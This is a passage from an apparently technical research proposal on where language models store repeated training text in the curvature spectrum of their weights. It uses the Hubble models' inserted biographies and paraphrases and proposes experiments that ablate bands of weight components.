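The entries treat each view on its own, but a mixture is more likely. Prose could sit where it does because of the background, while identifiers rise as their copies increase and then level off. All three views would then be partly right.

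Using two corpus sizes can separate curvature dilution from corpus dilution. A researcher could first recalculate the formula for the model trained on 100 billion tokens, using the weight a text would have in the larger corpus. Repeating the calculation in the model trained on 500 billion tokens would then show how weaker memory changes $k$. The researcher could also compare texts at nearly equal shares of the two corpora, since 256 copies in the larger corpus make up about the same share as 51 in the smaller, and the smaller has a group with 64 copies.

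The timing models are arguably the best check on saturation, because they differ in how well they remember a text while the text's share of the corpus stays the same. However, they exist only at 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and late copies may also leave recent traces in busy directions, where the traces of early copies have been lost.

### Biographies and paraphrases

Hubble's templated biographies are near-duplicates by design. Each uses the same sentence patterns to describe an invented person, giving their nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation and email address, along with a long random identifier that appears only in copies of that biography.

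If the biographies follow the overall ratios between copy levels, the template occurs about 514 times for every biography with 256 copies. A hundred such biographies would give it more than 50,000 occurrences. At a curvature of 100 per copy, these occurrences would add about 0.005, close to the background of 0.006 in the example. So the template might be the only text in Hubble repeated often enough to add about as much curvature as resemblance does.

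The test would compute curvature separately for the template's tokens and the identifier's tokens. If copies add up, the identifier's curvature should rise with its own biography's copy count, while the template's should be high in every biography, including those the model never saw. If saturation holds, the gap between them should be smaller at low copy counts, when the model assigns high probability to the template but not to the identifier. Measuring the same template in the standard model would separate repetition from resemblance, because the template's background there comes entirely from other text.

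The identifier must come at the end of the full biography in this test, because Wei and colleagues found that the models could generate identifiers when given all the preceding text but not when given only the person's name.

They also trained a 1B and an 8B model in which every repetition of a biography was a different paraphrase, and checked that each paraphrase kept all the personal details. When an attacker knew every other detail, the 8B model identified the missing one 89% of the time, compared with 100% after exact repetition. But at high copy counts, the paraphrase model did better than the exact-repetition model when the attacker knew only the name, so it seems to have learned the facts in a more flexible form.

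Given Shilov and colleagues' values for paraphrases, between 0.13 and 0.34, the overlap formula roughly predicts that in these models 256 paraphrases will add as much curvature along their shared direction as 34 to 88 exact copies. With saturation, 256 paraphrases could instead produce higher curvature than 256 exact copies, because the wording of a paraphrase stays hard to predict and each one keeps adding curvature after exact copies have stopped. That result in the 8B model would be hard to explain without saturation.

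### Removing bands of components

The second half of the experiment deletes weight components, one band of the curvature spectrum at a time, and records the loss on each text. This step is included because a network may store a passage's wording in lower-curvature directions than those it uses to process the passage.

Merullo and colleagues compared activations using four bands: the top 10% of directions, the next 15%, the next 25% and the bottom half. Broad bands make sense here too, because Merullo and colleagues caution that estimates of the lowest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable. Each layer needs its own test, since Bernstein and colleagues found memory at different places in the spectrum in different layers. The experiment could use half of the inserted texts to choose the layers and the other half to measure the result.

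The experiment would track the memory gap, the average loss on held-out texts minus the average loss on repeated texts of the same kind. Suppose the held-out and repeated losses are 3.0 and 0.5 before the edit and 3.2 and 1.9 after it. The gap has shrunk from 2.5 to 1.3, so the edit has erased 48% of the memory. The 0.2 rise in held-out loss is general damage.

Three controls would make this number easier to interpret:

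- **Texts matched on loss before the edit.** The comparison should pair texts with different copy counts but the same loss, because wide margins can protect a text wherever it is stored. The two texts' loss in the standard model should match too. Without that condition, the text with fewer copies would usually be an easier one.
- **Random removals of equal size.** For each band, delete randomly chosen components from the whole spectrum with the same total squared weight. If random deletion erases 40% of the memory and the band erases 48%, the band's place in the spectrum explains very little.
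- **Results for each copy count separately.** About half of all inserted copies belong to texts with 256 copies, so an average over copies would mostly describe that group. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) gives an example of the problem. It compares models trained with 4-bit and 16-bit numbers on artificial biographies seen up to 256 times. Weighted by frequency, the difference in loss was only 0.04, because half of the relevant tokens belonged to the most frequent facts, which both models recalled.

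The standard models are useful for a placebo test, because a text's assigned copy count should have no effect in them, but they are less suitable as a direct baseline. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), which also uses the Hubble pairs, reports that the standard and perturbed models sometimes disagree even on clean test questions. It therefore uses the standard model's answers for clean questions and the perturbed model's for contaminated ones. Combining the two models this way wouldn't work for curvature, because they have different weights and therefore different spectra. The main comparison should be with texts that have no copies in the same perturbed model's training data.

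### Counting copies once

Even if repeated text does rise in the spectrum, the researcher needs to know whether its direction serves one text or many. The participation ratio needs a correction for this purpose, which is to add up the copies of each text before squaring. If distinct text $j$ has $m_j$ copies, each with curvature $c_j$ along a direction, the effective number of texts that use the direction is

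$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j m_j c_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \left(m_j c_j\right)^2} .$$

Dividing this by the number of distinct texts gives a corrected participation ratio. The earlier random string with 10,000 copies and the shared direction had the same uncorrected ratio, but the effective number of texts is 1 for the string and 10,000 for the shared direction.

Sampling requires a further adjustment. Each ordinary passage in the 20-million-token sample stands for about 5,000 different passages in the corpus, so its squared curvature should be counted 5,000 times in the denominator. Treating the passage as one text with 5,000 copies would make ordinary directions look 5,000 times less widely used than they are.

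Near-duplicates can still distort the corrected ratio, because each biography counts as a distinct text. The simplest remedy is to recalculate the ratio with all the biographies merged into one. If the effective number then falls from hundreds to one, the direction is used almost only for the biographies' shared template.

### Results that would remain ambiguous

If a prose passage's place in the spectrum didn't change between 1 and 256 copies, that would fit both the view that resemblance decides and the view that copies add up. The second view allows for this result because even 256 copies are a tiny share of the corpus. Experiments on Hubble can measure how the copies' contribution grows, but they probably can't show repeated prose reaching the top of the spectrum.

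A new training run could separate the three views. A 100-token passage repeated 100,000 times would make up one passage in 10,000 of a 100-billion-token corpus, the share at which repeated text matched a shared direction in the earlier example. Ten such passages would take up 0.1% of the corpus, only slightly more than Hubble's existing insertions. Training the 1B model on 100 billion tokens took about 1,130 GPU-hours, so the experiment would need fairly little compute by the field's standards.

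A fall in $k$ with more copies wouldn't establish saturation either. The sharpest direction of a text may change as the model forgets and relearns the text, and $k$ would then describe different weights at different copy counts. If saturation is the cause, $k$ should fall roughly in line with the average $p(1-p)$ of the text's tokens. If $k$ fell much faster or slower than that, something else would be involved.

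Differences between prose and identifiers have a similar problem, since they may only reflect that the model is more certain of one than the other. Comparing tokens with the same predicted probability would help, although at low copy counts the model may predict few identifier tokens with any confidence.

The results would be hardest to interpret if memory survived the removal of low-curvature components more often at high copy counts, even among texts matched on loss. Extra copies may strengthen a few fragile tokens whose weakness the average loss hides. The memory could also be stored redundantly across several bands, so that no single removal erases it. Redundancy would be the more likely explanation if deleting the high-curvature bands also left the memory intact. If that deletion erased the memory but also ruined predictions on held-out text, it would provide almost no evidence of where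 the repeated text is stored.
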